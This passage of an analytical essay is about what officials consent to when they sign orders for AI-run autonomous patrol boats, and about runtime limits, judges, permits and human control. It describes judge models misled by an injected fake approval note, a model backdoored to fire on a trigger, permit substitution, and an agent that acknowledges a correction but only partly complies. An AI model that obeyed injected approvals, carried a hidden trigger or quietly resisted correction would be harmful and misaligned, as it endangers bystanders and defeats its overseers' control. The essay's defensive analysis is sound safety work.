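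Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their method does not verify intent or prevent misuse of legitimate permissions, and they say its biggest limitation is the difficulty of writing the right policy. They report detecting every attack in six categories with an overhead of 1.8 per cent. The paper describes only representative attacks and defers the full evaluation, so the perfect detection rate is weak evidence that the method would detect other kinds of attack. The scheme also depends on a trustworthy registry of the agents' public keys.

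A chain of signatures can also serve purely as a record. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes a protocol in which a person signs a token that states a purpose, a scope and, optionally, a maximum number of handoffs. Each handoff adds a signed entry that covers all the earlier ones. Anyone can verify the chain offline with a public key, the current session's identifier and the time, so the check would work on a boat whose radio is down.

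Dalugoda's protocol leaves other software to compare actions with the signed scope. An agent misled by an injected instruction can add a genuine entry that misdescribes its task, and the chain will still verify. In the protocol's first version, the issuer's key signs every entry, so the signatures alone cannot show which agent wrote each one.

### Why an enforced limit holds whatever the model outputs

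As *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues, a prompt cannot enforce a policy, and training a model to follow one is useful only as a first filter. Enforcement requires separate code that checks each proposed action before it takes effect and can block it.

Let *A* be the set of actions that the officials have signed as permissible in the current situation, and *a*₀ a safe fallback within that set. If the model proposes action *a*, the boat executes:

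$$E(a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a \in A \\ a_0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Both branches lead to an action in *A*, so every executed action lies in *A*. In the notation used before, for every possible combination of weights, template, prompt, runtime and context:

$$P(E(a) \notin A \mid w, t, p, r, c) = 0$$

This conclusion doesn't depend on predicting what the model will do. It holds if the model is updated without notice, at any sampling temperature, and even if an enemy writes every message the boat receives, as long as the enemy cannot influence the check itself. AP2's price ceilings and A-VIP's checks on shopping carts are limits of this kind.

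The set can also leave out an action. The draft defence bill from the US Senate Armed Services Committee would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association. Engineers could implement such a ban by giving the model no access to the launch command.

Ray (2026) works out in *What Can Be Enforced?* exactly which rules such code can enforce. Every violation of the rule must happen at a definite moment, and the code must be able to recognise that moment from the proposed action and the record of earlier actions. The code can therefore enforce "Fire a warning shot only after two hails". It cannot enforce a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation, because it cannot undo a payment if the confirmation never comes.

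Rules about sequences of actions matter because steps that are harmless on their own can cause harm together. A boat may be allowed to approach a trawler, block its path and shine a searchlight at it, but twenty such moves in a row could drive the trawler onto rocks. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) therefore applies policies to the whole path of actions so far. It also requires the policy check to be deterministic, so that an auditor who replays a path gets the same verdict.

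### The patrol order as a set of limits

The officials could attach a file of limits to their 20-word order. Simple code can check most of it.

| Signed limit | What the code compares | What could make the check wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Area: no shots from outside the zone | The boat's position with the zone's boundary | Forged satellite-navigation signals |
| Duration: no shots after 72 hours | The clock with the signed end time | Someone setting the clock back |
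| Ammunition: two warning shots per boat | A count of rounds fired | A counter that resets when the boat restarts |
| Warning: two hails before any shot | The boat's log of its own hails | A broken radio that logs hails without sending them |
| Force only against hostile intent | Nothing that simple code can calculate | Any error by whatever judges intent |

If the first four checks work and the gun accepts no other commands, the fleet will fire at most 80 warning shots, all from inside the zone and within 72 hours. A shared limit of 80 would be more flexible, but boats without radio contact cannot keep a shared count, so the officials would have to divide the shots in advance, even if boat 12 turns out to need three and boat 30 none.

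No limit can ensure that the boats keep unidentified vessels out, as the order requires, because refusing a boat's commands will not turn a trawler around. The officials get a guarantee about the harm the boats may do with their guns, but the rest of the job still depends on the model.

### What has to work for the limits to hold

According to *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the guarantee requires the code to intercept every relevant action before it takes effect. On a patrol boat, the code would have to check steering commands as well as firing commands, because a model with unchecked steering could ram a trawler.

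Correct code can still fail when its inputs are wrong. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that judges an unsafe move to be safe because its map is out of date or a pallet is hidden from its sensors. A checker should refuse an action if its evidence is too old or unreliable. It should also read the position and time from its own instruments, because a model that supplies those values can get past any limit on area or duration by supplying false ones.

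Engineers must also decide what happens when the checker crashes. The checks in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) are short functions that don't call a language model, and if one crashes, the agent's original action goes ahead. That avoids blocking legitimate requests and may be sensible for cancelling a booking, but a boat's gun should stay locked if its checker crashes.

The fallback action has to be designed as carefully as the check that blocks a command. Ray assumes that a blocked action has no external effect, but a boat moving at 25 knots keeps moving when the checker rejects a steering command. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) therefore makes the layer between a robot's plan and its movement responsible for recovery as well as permission. For the patrol, the fallback *a*₀ might be to slow down and turn away from the nearest vessel. Engineers would have to test this in crowded water.

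These conditions are hard to meet, but engineers can check a few hundred lines of ordinary code far more thoroughly than a model with billions of weights.

### Hostile intent needs a second judge

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) recommends enforcing a rule at run time only if, among other things, the code can observe the event beforehand and the decision rule is definite enough. "Hostile intent" is not definite enough, so unless the officials replace it with a coded rule, something else, probably another trained model, must judge whether intent is hostile.

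Ray asked 23 models to act as judges and score 132 instructions, 35 of which were attacks. When Ray set each judge's threshold to miss at most 5 per cent of attacks, every judge had to block every instruction. This was partly because the sample was small, and half of the 35 attacks were too few for the method to certify a less strict threshold. At a target of 10 per cent, Google's Gemma-2-9B missed 1 per cent of attacks but blocked 78 per cent of the harmless instructions.

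The judges were also easy to mislead. For eight of the eleven judges in that test, adding a 16-token note that an administrator had already approved the action raised the share of missed attacks by 20 to 60 percentage points. On the patrol, a false radio call from "fleet command" might similarly mislead a model that judges hostile intent.

In a further experiment, a small agent worked through 949 tasks under attack, with a judge able to block each of its actions.

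| Result | No judge | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 4.7% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| Actions the judge blocked | None | 12% | 78% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The lenient judge's improvement could be due to chance. The strict judge clearly stopped attacks, but it also blocked most of the agent's actions and changed what the agent tried next. In a paired comparison on 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict judge and five succeeded only with it. The agent and both judges were small models, so larger ones may do better, but the trade-off between missed attacks and blocked work applies to any judge that makes mistakes.

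A second judge helps most when its errors are independent of the first model's. Suppose the patrol model proposes to fire on 2 per cent of harmless vessels, and the judge wrongly accepts 10 per cent of those proposals. The boats then fire on 0.2 per cent of harmless vessels. But if both models read the same false report of gunfire, the judge might accept 80 per cent of the proposals. The boats would then fire on 1.6 per cent of harmless vessels, compared with 2 per cent if there were no judge.

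*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) proposes treating a trained judge's verdict as evidence, never as permission. If the verdict alone can release an action, nothing stops the action when the judge is wrong. On the boats, the judge could veto a shot, but its approval would not override the limits on area, time and ammunition.

Engineers can also require the model to give its reasons for an action in a form that code can check. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system in which the agent fills in fixed fields, such as the target, the expected effect and the evidence it used, and code compares them with records the agent cannot edit. The system blocks the action if the fields contradict the records, but a match gives the agent no new authority. In scenarios Zhu and Wang wrote themselves, the system blocked all 96 contradictions.

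To propose a shot, the boat would have to identify the target vessel and the camera report behind its decision. Code could confirm that the report exists, is recent and concerns that vessel, but not that the object in the picture was a gun. Much of the uncertainty would shift from the model's interpretation of "hostile intent" to the software that labels the camera's images.

### A separate signature for each action

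The strictest arrangement is to sign each action just before it happens. In *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026), a verifier issues a short-lived, single-use permit for one exact action. The component that carries out the action checks the permit's signature, its expiry and who is using it. It also checks that nobody has revoked the permission or already used the permit.

They also check how the action changes on its way through the system. In their example, software approves a payment to "merchant 9", and a later component has to translate that name into a bank account. If that component substitutes an attacker's account and signs the result, the signature is still valid. The verifier therefore requires a separate signed record from a trusted directory showing which account belongs to merchant 9.

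The same could happen at sea if an officer approves a warning shot across the bow of radar track 317 and the radar software then gives that number to a ferry passing close to the original vessel. A permit should therefore tie the track to the position, image and time that the officer saw, and lapse if they no longer match.

Zheng and Yang's full system allowed no harmful actions in 2,560 simulated attacks, while the best incomplete version allowed one in 65.6 per cent of the attacks. The full system also completed all 700 ordinary tasks and referred all 200 ambiguous ones to a person, and a typical action took about 7 milliseconds. The researchers chose the 32 kinds of fault that the attacks cover, so the results show that the system meets its specification but don't measure how often real attackers would succeed. The guarantee also assumes that the directory, the keys and the checking code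 are sound.

When a person does the signing, their attention is more limited than computing time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so in an experiment the company also showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each, among ordinary requests. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command came early in a session and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

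An automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to promote the classifier. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, so naval officers would probably be more careful when approving gunfire. Still, the decline over a session is a reason not to ask for many signatures. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent submitted for approval, which suggests that people examine a few large decisions more closely than many small ones.

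Reviewing the patrol's 172,800 decisions at five seconds each would take 240 hours. If each decision needed three signatures, ten officials would have to work all 72 hours without a break. Requiring a signature only for aimed fire would leave a manageable number of decisions to sign. The three officials could name a watch officer in the signed order and limit which permits that officer may sign.

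Requiring a signed permit for every target would also make the boats semi-autonomous weapons, as one US bill defines them. The bill, published on govinfo, defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets that a human operator has already selected.

### Speed, jamming and adaptability

A navy that must sign every shot may see little reason to buy autonomous boats. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) finds that autonomy is most valuable when decisions must be fast or communications are cut off, which is also when a human fail-safe is missing. Limits narrow enough to determine every movement would also remove the benefit of using a model, because a boat with only one permitted action in each situation is running a conventional program.

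That is a good argument against limiting everything, but not against limiting the use of force. Burak Oktenli, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, proposes a separate layer that governs a system's authority to act according to the stakes of the action. A machine could reposition or collect sensor data freely, but it would need a person's approval for a strike that risks irreversible harm, and it would abort if approval didn't come in time. Oktenli describes a requirement, not a tested design.

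Parts of this approach already exist. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* (2026) describes two programs for uncrewed US combat aircraft, Anduril's Lattice and Shield AI's Hivemind, which propose actions but do not authorise lethal force themselves. Hivemind also has independent monitors that keep the aircraft within predefined limits.

Whether there is time to get a signature depends on the threat. A boat approaching at 25 knots takes about 39 seconds to cover 500 metres, which may be long enough for an officer who is already watching to sign. A missile at 300 metres per second covers three kilometres in ten seconds. A rule that suits the boat would make a defence against the missile useless, so the officials would need different limits for each.

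Jamming is a harder problem, because if the boats cannot fire without a permit, an enemy who blocks the radio can sail into the zone without being shot at. In another article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli replies that giving a weapon full authority when its evidence is poor "simply converts uncertainty into permission". He suggests deciding in advance what a cut-off weapon may still do, such as navigate, track and relay data. Permissions should shrink as soon as the evidence fails and return only after the evidence has stayed good for some time. Otherwise, an enemy could restore a weapon's permission to fire by pausing the jamming for a second.

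Oktenli notes that under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its limits on time and area should already stop or ask its operator. This rule protects fishermen without keeping the enemy out. For a patrol among fishing boats, losing the zone for a few hours is probably better than killing a harmless crew, but a fleet guarding a port against an invasion might reasonably choose the opposite.

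Limits can lead to deaths as well as failed missions. A boat that may not leave its zone cannot pick up a drowning sailor 100 metres outside it, unless the officials have signed an exception for rescues. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* reports a test on simulated office tasks in which an agent completed 62.5 per cent of ordinary tasks under one policy and 33.2 per cent under a stricter one, so the wording of a limit can matter as much as the decision to have one.

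The officials might sign one exception for jamming that lets a boat fire back once without a permit if its own hull sensors detect gunfire. Simple code could enforce this, and the boat could defend itself without a working radio. But an enemy who learned of the exception could shoot from behind a ferry, and nobody on shore could stop the boat from firing back.

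## What the approver has consented to

When a boat fires back past a ferry, the officials' exception for jamming allows the shot. The officials read and understood the exception, but they may never have thought of a ferry. Whether they consented to the shot depends on what they approved besides the text when they signed it.

To compare possible answers, it helps to keep the harm the same and change only its cause. Suppose that in hour 40 of the patrol, boat 31 fires an aimed shot at a harmless fishing boat inside the zone and kills one of the crew. Along with the order, the officials had signed limits for ordinary code to enforce: one aimed shot per boat, inside the zone, within 72 hours and after two hails. The shot met all of these limits. The boat might have fired for any of five reasons:

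- Replaced model: after the officials signed, the supplier installed a newer model, which fired where the old one would have held its position.
- False report: a message claimed that the crew had already shot at another vessel.
- Rare random outcome: the model gave "fire" a probability of one in 10,000, and the runtime happened to pick it.
- Foreseeable misreading: the model counted a fast approach with no reply to hails as hostile intent, but the crew's radio was broken.
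- Hidden backdoor: an engineer had secretly trained the model to fire on any vessel that broadcasts a particular destination, and this one did.

### Five answers

There are at least five ways to describe what the officials approved:

- the bytes alone, and no action by any boat;
- the order as they meant it;
- the range of behaviour that they could reasonably have foreseen;
- whatever the system does under the order;
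- any action inside the enforced limits.

The table shows whether each answer would make the fatal shot something the officials approved.

| Cause of the shot | Bytes alone | Order as meant | Foreseeable range | Whatever the system does | Inside the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced model | No | No | Only if they had reason to expect an update | Only if "the system" includes the new model | Yes |
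| False report | No | Depends on what they meant by "shows" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rare random outcome | No | No | Yes, if tests had revealed the risk | Yes | Yes |
| Foreseeable misreading | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden backdoor | No | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes |

The five answers never all agree. Even people who accept that the officials' meaning is what counts disagree about the false report. The shot was outside the order if the officials meant vessels that really are hostile, but inside it if they meant vessels that appear hostile on a credible report.

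The last two columns look alike because the shot met every limit. They would differ if boat 31's ammunition counter had reset and the boat had fired a second time, because that shot would break a limit but still be something the system did under the order. If the officials had forbidden aimed fire altogether, working checks would have prevented the death in all five versions.

People sign orders to get something done, so their approval must cover some conduct. Cryptographically, a signature covers only the bytes that were signed. But if the officials had approved only those bytes, they would not have approved even the conduct they wanted, such as a polite hail to a smuggler, and their approval would be pointless.

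### What a permission covers

Philosophers have studied a similar problem in medicine, where a patient agrees to an operation without knowing everything that will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes a person as consenting to an act "under a certain description". O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, argues that consent to one description does not automatically extend to the act's logical implications, its consequences or its more specific aspects. For example, O'Neill holds that a patient who agrees to a genetic test without understanding what a positive result would mean has not consented to receiving the bad news.

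The officials approved force against "a vessel that shows hostile intent". In the false-report version, boat 31 fired at an unarmed fishing boat that fitted this description on the information the model had. On O'Neill's view, their approval does not extend to the description "an unarmed fishing boat", even though both descriptions refer to the same boat.

Taken strictly, this view also means that the officials never consented to a particular shot at a real attacker, because that too is a more specific aspect of what they approved. O'Neill accepts that people consent to rather little, and concludes that consent can justify rather little. Three willingly given signatures are therefore not enough to justify the patrol order. The officials also need good reasons to think that the boats will act acceptably, which they can get only from evidence about the boats.

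Manson's *The Scope of Consent* distinguishes what an act of consent permits from what the person had in mind, which leaves more room for approval of things that nobody pictured. A woman who lets a visitor into her home presumably permits the visitor to sit on the left side of the sofa, even if she never thought about it. She does not thereby let in someone else or allow the visitor to kiss her. Similarly, the officials could approve a hail in sector C at three in the morning without imagining it, but a shot set off by a secret destination code is more like the kiss, which the woman's permission did not cover.

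Dougherty's chapter *The Permissive Intention Principle* examines the view that the consent-giver's intentions determine where a permission ends. The argument for it is that control over whether to consent is worth little without control over what one consents to. This view is hard to apply when three officials sign. Suppose one meant to allow force only against vessels that have fired, another also against vessels that are aiming a weapon, and the third also against vessels that approach at speed. If the order permits only what all three intended, the strictest official has set the rule without anyone noticing. Also, the boats can access these intentions only through the text.

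On Dougherty's preferred view, the scope of consent depends on the available evidence about how to interpret what the person expressed. For the patrol order, that evidence would include the wording, the briefing and the navy's usual practice, and might include test results. If the supplier had shown the officials that the model treats a fast, silent approach as hostile, and they signed without changing the wording, they would find it harder to deny later that the order allowed the model to do so.

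Uncertainty about the outcome does not by itself make approval invalid. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* treats a volunteer's consent to receive an experimental vaccine as valid, even though the trial exists because nobody knows everything about the vaccine. But the volunteer knows that it is a trial. An official who believes that a language model carries out an order as exactly as a calculator adds numbers is more like a volunteer who thinks the vaccine is already proven.

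This literature gives little support to the view that the officials consented to whatever the system does. That view treats them as agreeing to everything they did not rule out, and O'Neill warns that this kind of tacit consent is "too capacious". People stay silent about many things because they have not noticed them, so the fact that the order does not mention backdoors is no evidence that the officials accepted one.

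According to Dougherty's *Consent*, permissive consent releases other people from duties. A patient can release a surgeon from the duty not to cut because the surgeon owes that duty to the patient. The officials cannot waive the duty not to shoot a harmless fisherman, because it is owed to the fisherman, and this is an important limit on the medical comparison. Their signatures authorise the boats to act on the state's behalf. Theories of consent can help settle how far that authorisation extends, but even a shot within it may wrong the person it hits.

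### Human control when nobody is watching

In debates about weapons, the usual term for this problem is "meaningful human control". Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, traces the term to Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36, who asked the British government to require such control over individual attacks. The patrol fails that standard because no person takes part in any single decision to fire.

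As Wood explains, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different standard in 2018. Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Their tracing condition requires that the system's actions can be traced back to a proper moral understanding held by at least one relevant person. Neither condition requires someone to watch every action, which is an advantage because people build AI to solve problems with relatively little direct human control (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*).

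The tracking condition separates the five versions more finely than the question of what the officials approved. The backdoored model responded to a destination code, which is not a reason to fire. In the random version, the model's scores favoured holding fire, but it fired because of a randomly drawn number. The model that misread the silent approach responded to something relevant but gave it far too much weight. The model that received the false report responded to the right kind of reason, an attack on another vessel, but the attack had not happened.

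Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons would fail the tracking condition because they could not follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust to everything morally relevant around them. Language models weaken this argument somewhat, since they can at least process a sentence about surrender or a broken radio. But they interpret the same rules inconsistently, so they cannot yet be relied on to give such facts the right weight.

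Wood rejects the condition itself, because a thermostat is under its owner's control although it responds to no moral reasons. If the owner forgets that a visitor with a medical condition needs a warm room, the owner is at fault, and the thermostat is still under control. Wood therefore argues that people can control a weapon by setting its limits beforehand, even if nobody can guide or stop it once it is deployed. A stricter rule would also forbid some existing missile defences, which have to react without waiting for a person.

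In Wood's main example, an anti-tank weapon's radar, sound and vibration sensors can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A commander who knows this can keep the weapon away from building sites, or use it at night when farm machinery is unlikely to be out. Used this way, the weapon extends the commander's will. If it still hits a bulldozer, the commander had control and took a known risk, much like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building that might contain civilians.

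Wood limits this defence to competent users who can foresee reasonably well what the system will do, and excludes systems that keep learning in the field. The boats' weights stay fixed during a patrol, so the boats may meet the last condition. It is less clear that the officials can foresee enough. Hostile intent, unlike a tank, has no measurable profile, so they cannot list the harmless vessels that the model is likely to mistake for hostile ones, the way the commander could list bulldozers.

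Wood also describes "will-offloading" systems, which people use to hand over their judgement instead of extending it. The chief example is software that recommends targets to officers who defer to it. Wood places autonomous weapons in a different category because their users must decide in advance what the weapon should attack. Officials who sign the words "hostile intent" and leave the model to interpret them have not fully made that decision. By Wood's own reasoning, the vaguer the order, the more the boats resemble the targeting software. An order that allows the boats to fire only on a vessel that has already fired would fit the defence better.

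Even where the defence succeeds, it establishes less than consent. Wood holds that someone who shoots blindly into the air still controls the gun, and is using it negligently and criminally. Control in this sense explains why we can blame a person for an outcome they never approved.

### Authority in law and the programmer's state of mind

The law has long distinguished what a person agreed to from what binds them. An agent acts for another person, the principal. The agent has actual authority to do what the principal has expressly or implicitly allowed. The agent has apparent, or ostensible, authority to do something when the principal leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may do it. If a shop owner privately tells the manager to spend no more than $10,000 on stock, and a supplier who doesn't know about the limit sells the manager $15,000 worth, the owner may have to pay.

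A boat's model is not a legal person, so agency law applies to it only by analogy. The signed order resembles actual authority, interpreted much as the officials meant it. Apparent authority would matter if boat 12 radioed a trawler permission to cross the zone. The crew would have good reason to believe a naval vessel, and the navy could not fairly treat them as intruders just because no official had approved the message. Apparent authority protects people who rely on what an agent appears entitled to do. The dead fisherman did not rely on any such appearance, so apparent authority does not help decide whether the officials authorised the shot.

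The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) dealt with a closer case, in which two companies' programs made contracts that no person had seen. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software that one of B2C2's directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost entirely himself. The software needed prices from other orders on the exchange, so Boonen gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, in case there were none.

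In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update one of its programs, which lost access to outside prices. Few orders were left on the exchange. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans and automatically bought ether for them at the best offer available, which was at Boonen's fallback price. In 13 trades, the customers paid about 250 times the market rate, and B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

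Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 had known it. No one at B2C2 had known of any mistake at the time, because the programs traded on their own. Four of the five judges decided that the state of mind that counts is the programmer's, from the time of programming until the contract forms. They asked whether Boonen had written the fallback price knowing that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, and meaning to profit from that. They found that he had not. To expect these trades, he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events". B2C2 won on the contract claim.

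The majority asked whether programmers could foresee the type of mistake, and did not expect them to foresee its precise details. This matters when the foreseeability answer is applied to the patrol, because one can make almost any accident foreseeable or unforeseeable by describing it in less or more detail. It is easy to foresee that a boat might wrongly fire on a fishing boat, but not that Boat 31 would fire because of a destination code. The court's approach suggests a level of detail in between, such as "the model mistakes silence for hostility" or "someone has sabotaged the model".

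The majority also took into account what the programmer, or the person running the program, learns after it is written. Suppose an official hears at hour 20 that two boats have aimed at vessels with broken radios, and lets the order stand even though the radio link to the boats works. By hour 40, the official can no longer claim to have approved only what they foresaw on the day they signed.

Judge Jonathan Mance dissented. He thought the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have concluded if they had known the circumstances of the trades. Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", which showed that he recognised an error at once. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," Mance wrote. Applied to the patrol, his test would resemble the order-as-meant answer. The result would depend on whether the officials would have recognised the shot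 as an error if they had seen what was really happening, and they would have in all five versions. However, Mance could propose to undo the trades because B2C2 could return the bitcoin, whereas a court cannot undo a shot.

The majority's rule fits language models badly because it depends on B2C2's program being deterministic and doing only what Boonen had programmed it to do. The patrol model's response to a silent trawler emerged from training on a vast amount of text and was not written by anyone, so there may be no programmer whose state of mind explains it. The trial judge expected the law to develop for computers that could be said to have a mind of their own. Also, unlike the fishing crew, the traders had chosen to deal through algorithms and accept the results.

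### Human captains under the same order

One might object that a signed order never fixed what a human subordinate would do either. If boat 31 had a captain and crew, each version would have a human counterpart. The captain could be replaced halfway through the patrol, receive a false report, have one terrible lapse despite being normally careful, misunderstand "hostile intent", or secretly be working for the enemy. Governments have sent out warships under vague orders for centuries, and few people think those orders were meaningless.

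The objection is right that it would be unfair to expect officials who sign to predict a machine's every action, when nobody ever asked this of them with captains. But officials who rely on a captain also rely on many things besides the order, and the boats have only some of them.

Armed forces teach officers to look for the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and the result the commander wants. If a captain knows that the officials want the zone empty because divers are clearing mines at its northern end, the captain can let fishermen shelter from a storm in the south. The navy can give a model the same statement by adding a sentence to the mission file, which takes little effort and would probably help, but it is uncertain whether the model would also conclude that the fishermen can shelter there.

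A captain's long training makes this less of a worry. The captain has studied the same rules as the commanders and has sailed with them in exercises, so they have some idea of how the captain will take a phrase. For AI agents, Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes that operators write down what they mean by each of *N* typical instructions. Testers then compare this with the agent's interpretation, including in situations that a hostile team has manipulated, and calculate a score:

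$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d(\text{intended}_i, \text{actual}_i)$$

Here *d* is the difference in meaning, from 0 for none to 1 for the greatest possible. Writing the meanings down is useful in itself, because it would have exposed the three officials' different ideas of hostility before they signed. But the score is an average, so it can hide a serious error. An agent that interprets 99 instructions perfectly and gets the hundredth completely wrong scores 0.99, and Sahoo's monitoring system raises an alert only below 0.7.

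Before sailing, a captain might also ask whether a vessel with a dead radio counts as hostile, and the officials would realise that they had not thought about it. Engineers could have the model list doubtful cases for the officials too, which would be one of the easiest improvements to make. At sea, the subordinate also has to act on corrections. Sahoo warns that an agent may acknowledge a correction but absorb it into its existing plan. In an invented scenario, a commander tells surveillance drones to ignore a suspected target, and one drone confirms the instruction but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time elsewhere. Human subordinates do this too, but a commander who knows them may hear their reluctance.

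Personal liability is harder to reproduce. A captain who kills a fisherman may face a court martial, and captains have a duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders. The prospect of punishment gives them a reason to check before they fire, and a trial lets the victim's family hold someone to account. No punishment of a model would serve either purpose. Engineers can train a model to refuse unlawful orders, but if it obeys one, people have to bear the responsibility.

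The boats are also more likely than captains to all make the same mistake at once. Suppose each of forty captains has a 5 per cent chance of misinterpreting the order, independently of the others. The officials should expect two to get it wrong, and the chance that ten or more do is about one in 50,000. Now suppose the boats all run copies of one model, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the model misinterprets the order in a way that every copy shares. The expected number of errors is still two, but there is a 5 per cent chance that all forty boats get it wrong.

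The contrast is less sharp in practice, because real captains attend the same courses and so are not fully independent, and copies of a model can differ through random sampling and what each boat sees. Copies are also easier to correct, since engineers who find a shared misreading in testing can fix it on every boat at once, whereas forty captains would each have to learn. That helps only if the engineers find it before the patrol. If officials hear during the patrol that one captain has fired on a fishing boat, they can reasonably hope that the others will not, but if one copy has done so because of a misreading, they should assume that the other thirty-nine might.

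Copies may also react to one another. Sahoo describes how one compromised agent's odd behaviour could make others act defensively, which makes them look odd too and spreads the problem through the group. Each reaction may be sensible given what that agent can observe. An outsider who saw the whole group behaving strangely might suspect a common cause and hold back, but a group of identical models has no outsider to do so.

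### Consent, risk and answerability

Some of the disagreement between the five answers comes from not distinguishing between consenting to an act, accepting a risk and being answerable for an outcome. A patient who agrees to an operation with a 1 per cent risk of nerve damage consents to the operation and accepts the risk, but does not consent to the damage. If the damage happens because the hospital maintained its equipment poorly, the hospital is answerable for it, even though nobody there wanted it.

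The officials consented to the acts that their order called for on a fair reading of its words. This is close to what they meant, but it leaves out any intentions they kept to themselves. They also accepted the risks that they knew about or would have learned about by asking obvious questions. Foreseeability is therefore a good guide to the risks they accepted, but not to the acts they consented to.

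Officials can properly accept a risk only if they know roughly how large it is. With the independent one-in-10,000 chance per decision used earlier, limiting the system to one aimed shot per boat would reduce the expected number of shots in 72 hours from 17 to about 14, assuming the boats had made the required hails. An official who signs knowing that figure has accepted about 14 wrongful shots, without consenting to any particular one. An official who hears only a reliability percentage has probably not understood the risk. With the limit, officials also know that the worst case is forty aimed shots if the checks work.

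Being answerable depends less on what a person had in mind. The Geneva Conventions' First Additional Protocol makes commanders responsible for a subordinate's crimes if they knew, or had information from which they should have known, about the crimes and did not do what they could to stop them. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, describes how awkwardly this rule fits AI. In its example, a commander has ninety seconds to authorise a strike that a partner country's model has recommended. The commander must answer for the recommendation of a model they neither built nor reviewed and cannot fully audit, and no published Australian doctrine sets the standard for doing so.

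Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* divides responsibility among designers, who choose the training data and the interface; commanders, who decide where and when to use the weapon; and operators, who watch it and can stop it. Commanders don't have to know how to program, but they do need to understand the risks thoroughly. Dividing responsibility this way is more realistic than blaming whoever was nearest to the trigger, but it can leave everyone with too small a share to matter unless someone decides the shares in advance.

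This table applies the three relations to the fatal shot. The last column is a proposal for dividing responsibility fairly and does not describe current law.

| Cause of the shot | Did the officials consent to it? | Did they accept the risk? | Who should answer for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced model | No | Only if they had reason to expect an update | Whoever installed the model, and the officials if they let the order run on any model |
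| False report | To firing on an attacker, but not on a harmless crew | Yes | The sender, and the officials if they demanded too little evidence |
| Rare random outcome | No | Yes, if they saw the test results | The officials, for choosing to run the risk, and the supplier if it hid the results |
| Foreseeable misreading | No | Yes | The officials, and the testers if they failed to report it |
| Hidden backdoor | No | At most a general risk of sabotage | The engineer, and whoever vetted the model carelessly |

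The officials are at least partly answerable in most of these versions, but in none of them did they consent to shooting a harmless crew. An official who says "I never approved that" after the patrol may be telling the truth and still have to resign. A navy cannot use three valid signatures to prove that the officials wanted what happened.

When they sign, the three officials could attach a short statement to the order listing the acts they are ordering, the risks they have been told about, with figures, and the person who will answer for each part of the system. The boats would not need this statement to operate, but investigators would need to read it in an inquiry. If the supplier could not give a figure for wrongful shots, the officials would have to write "unknown", and some of them might then decide not to sign.
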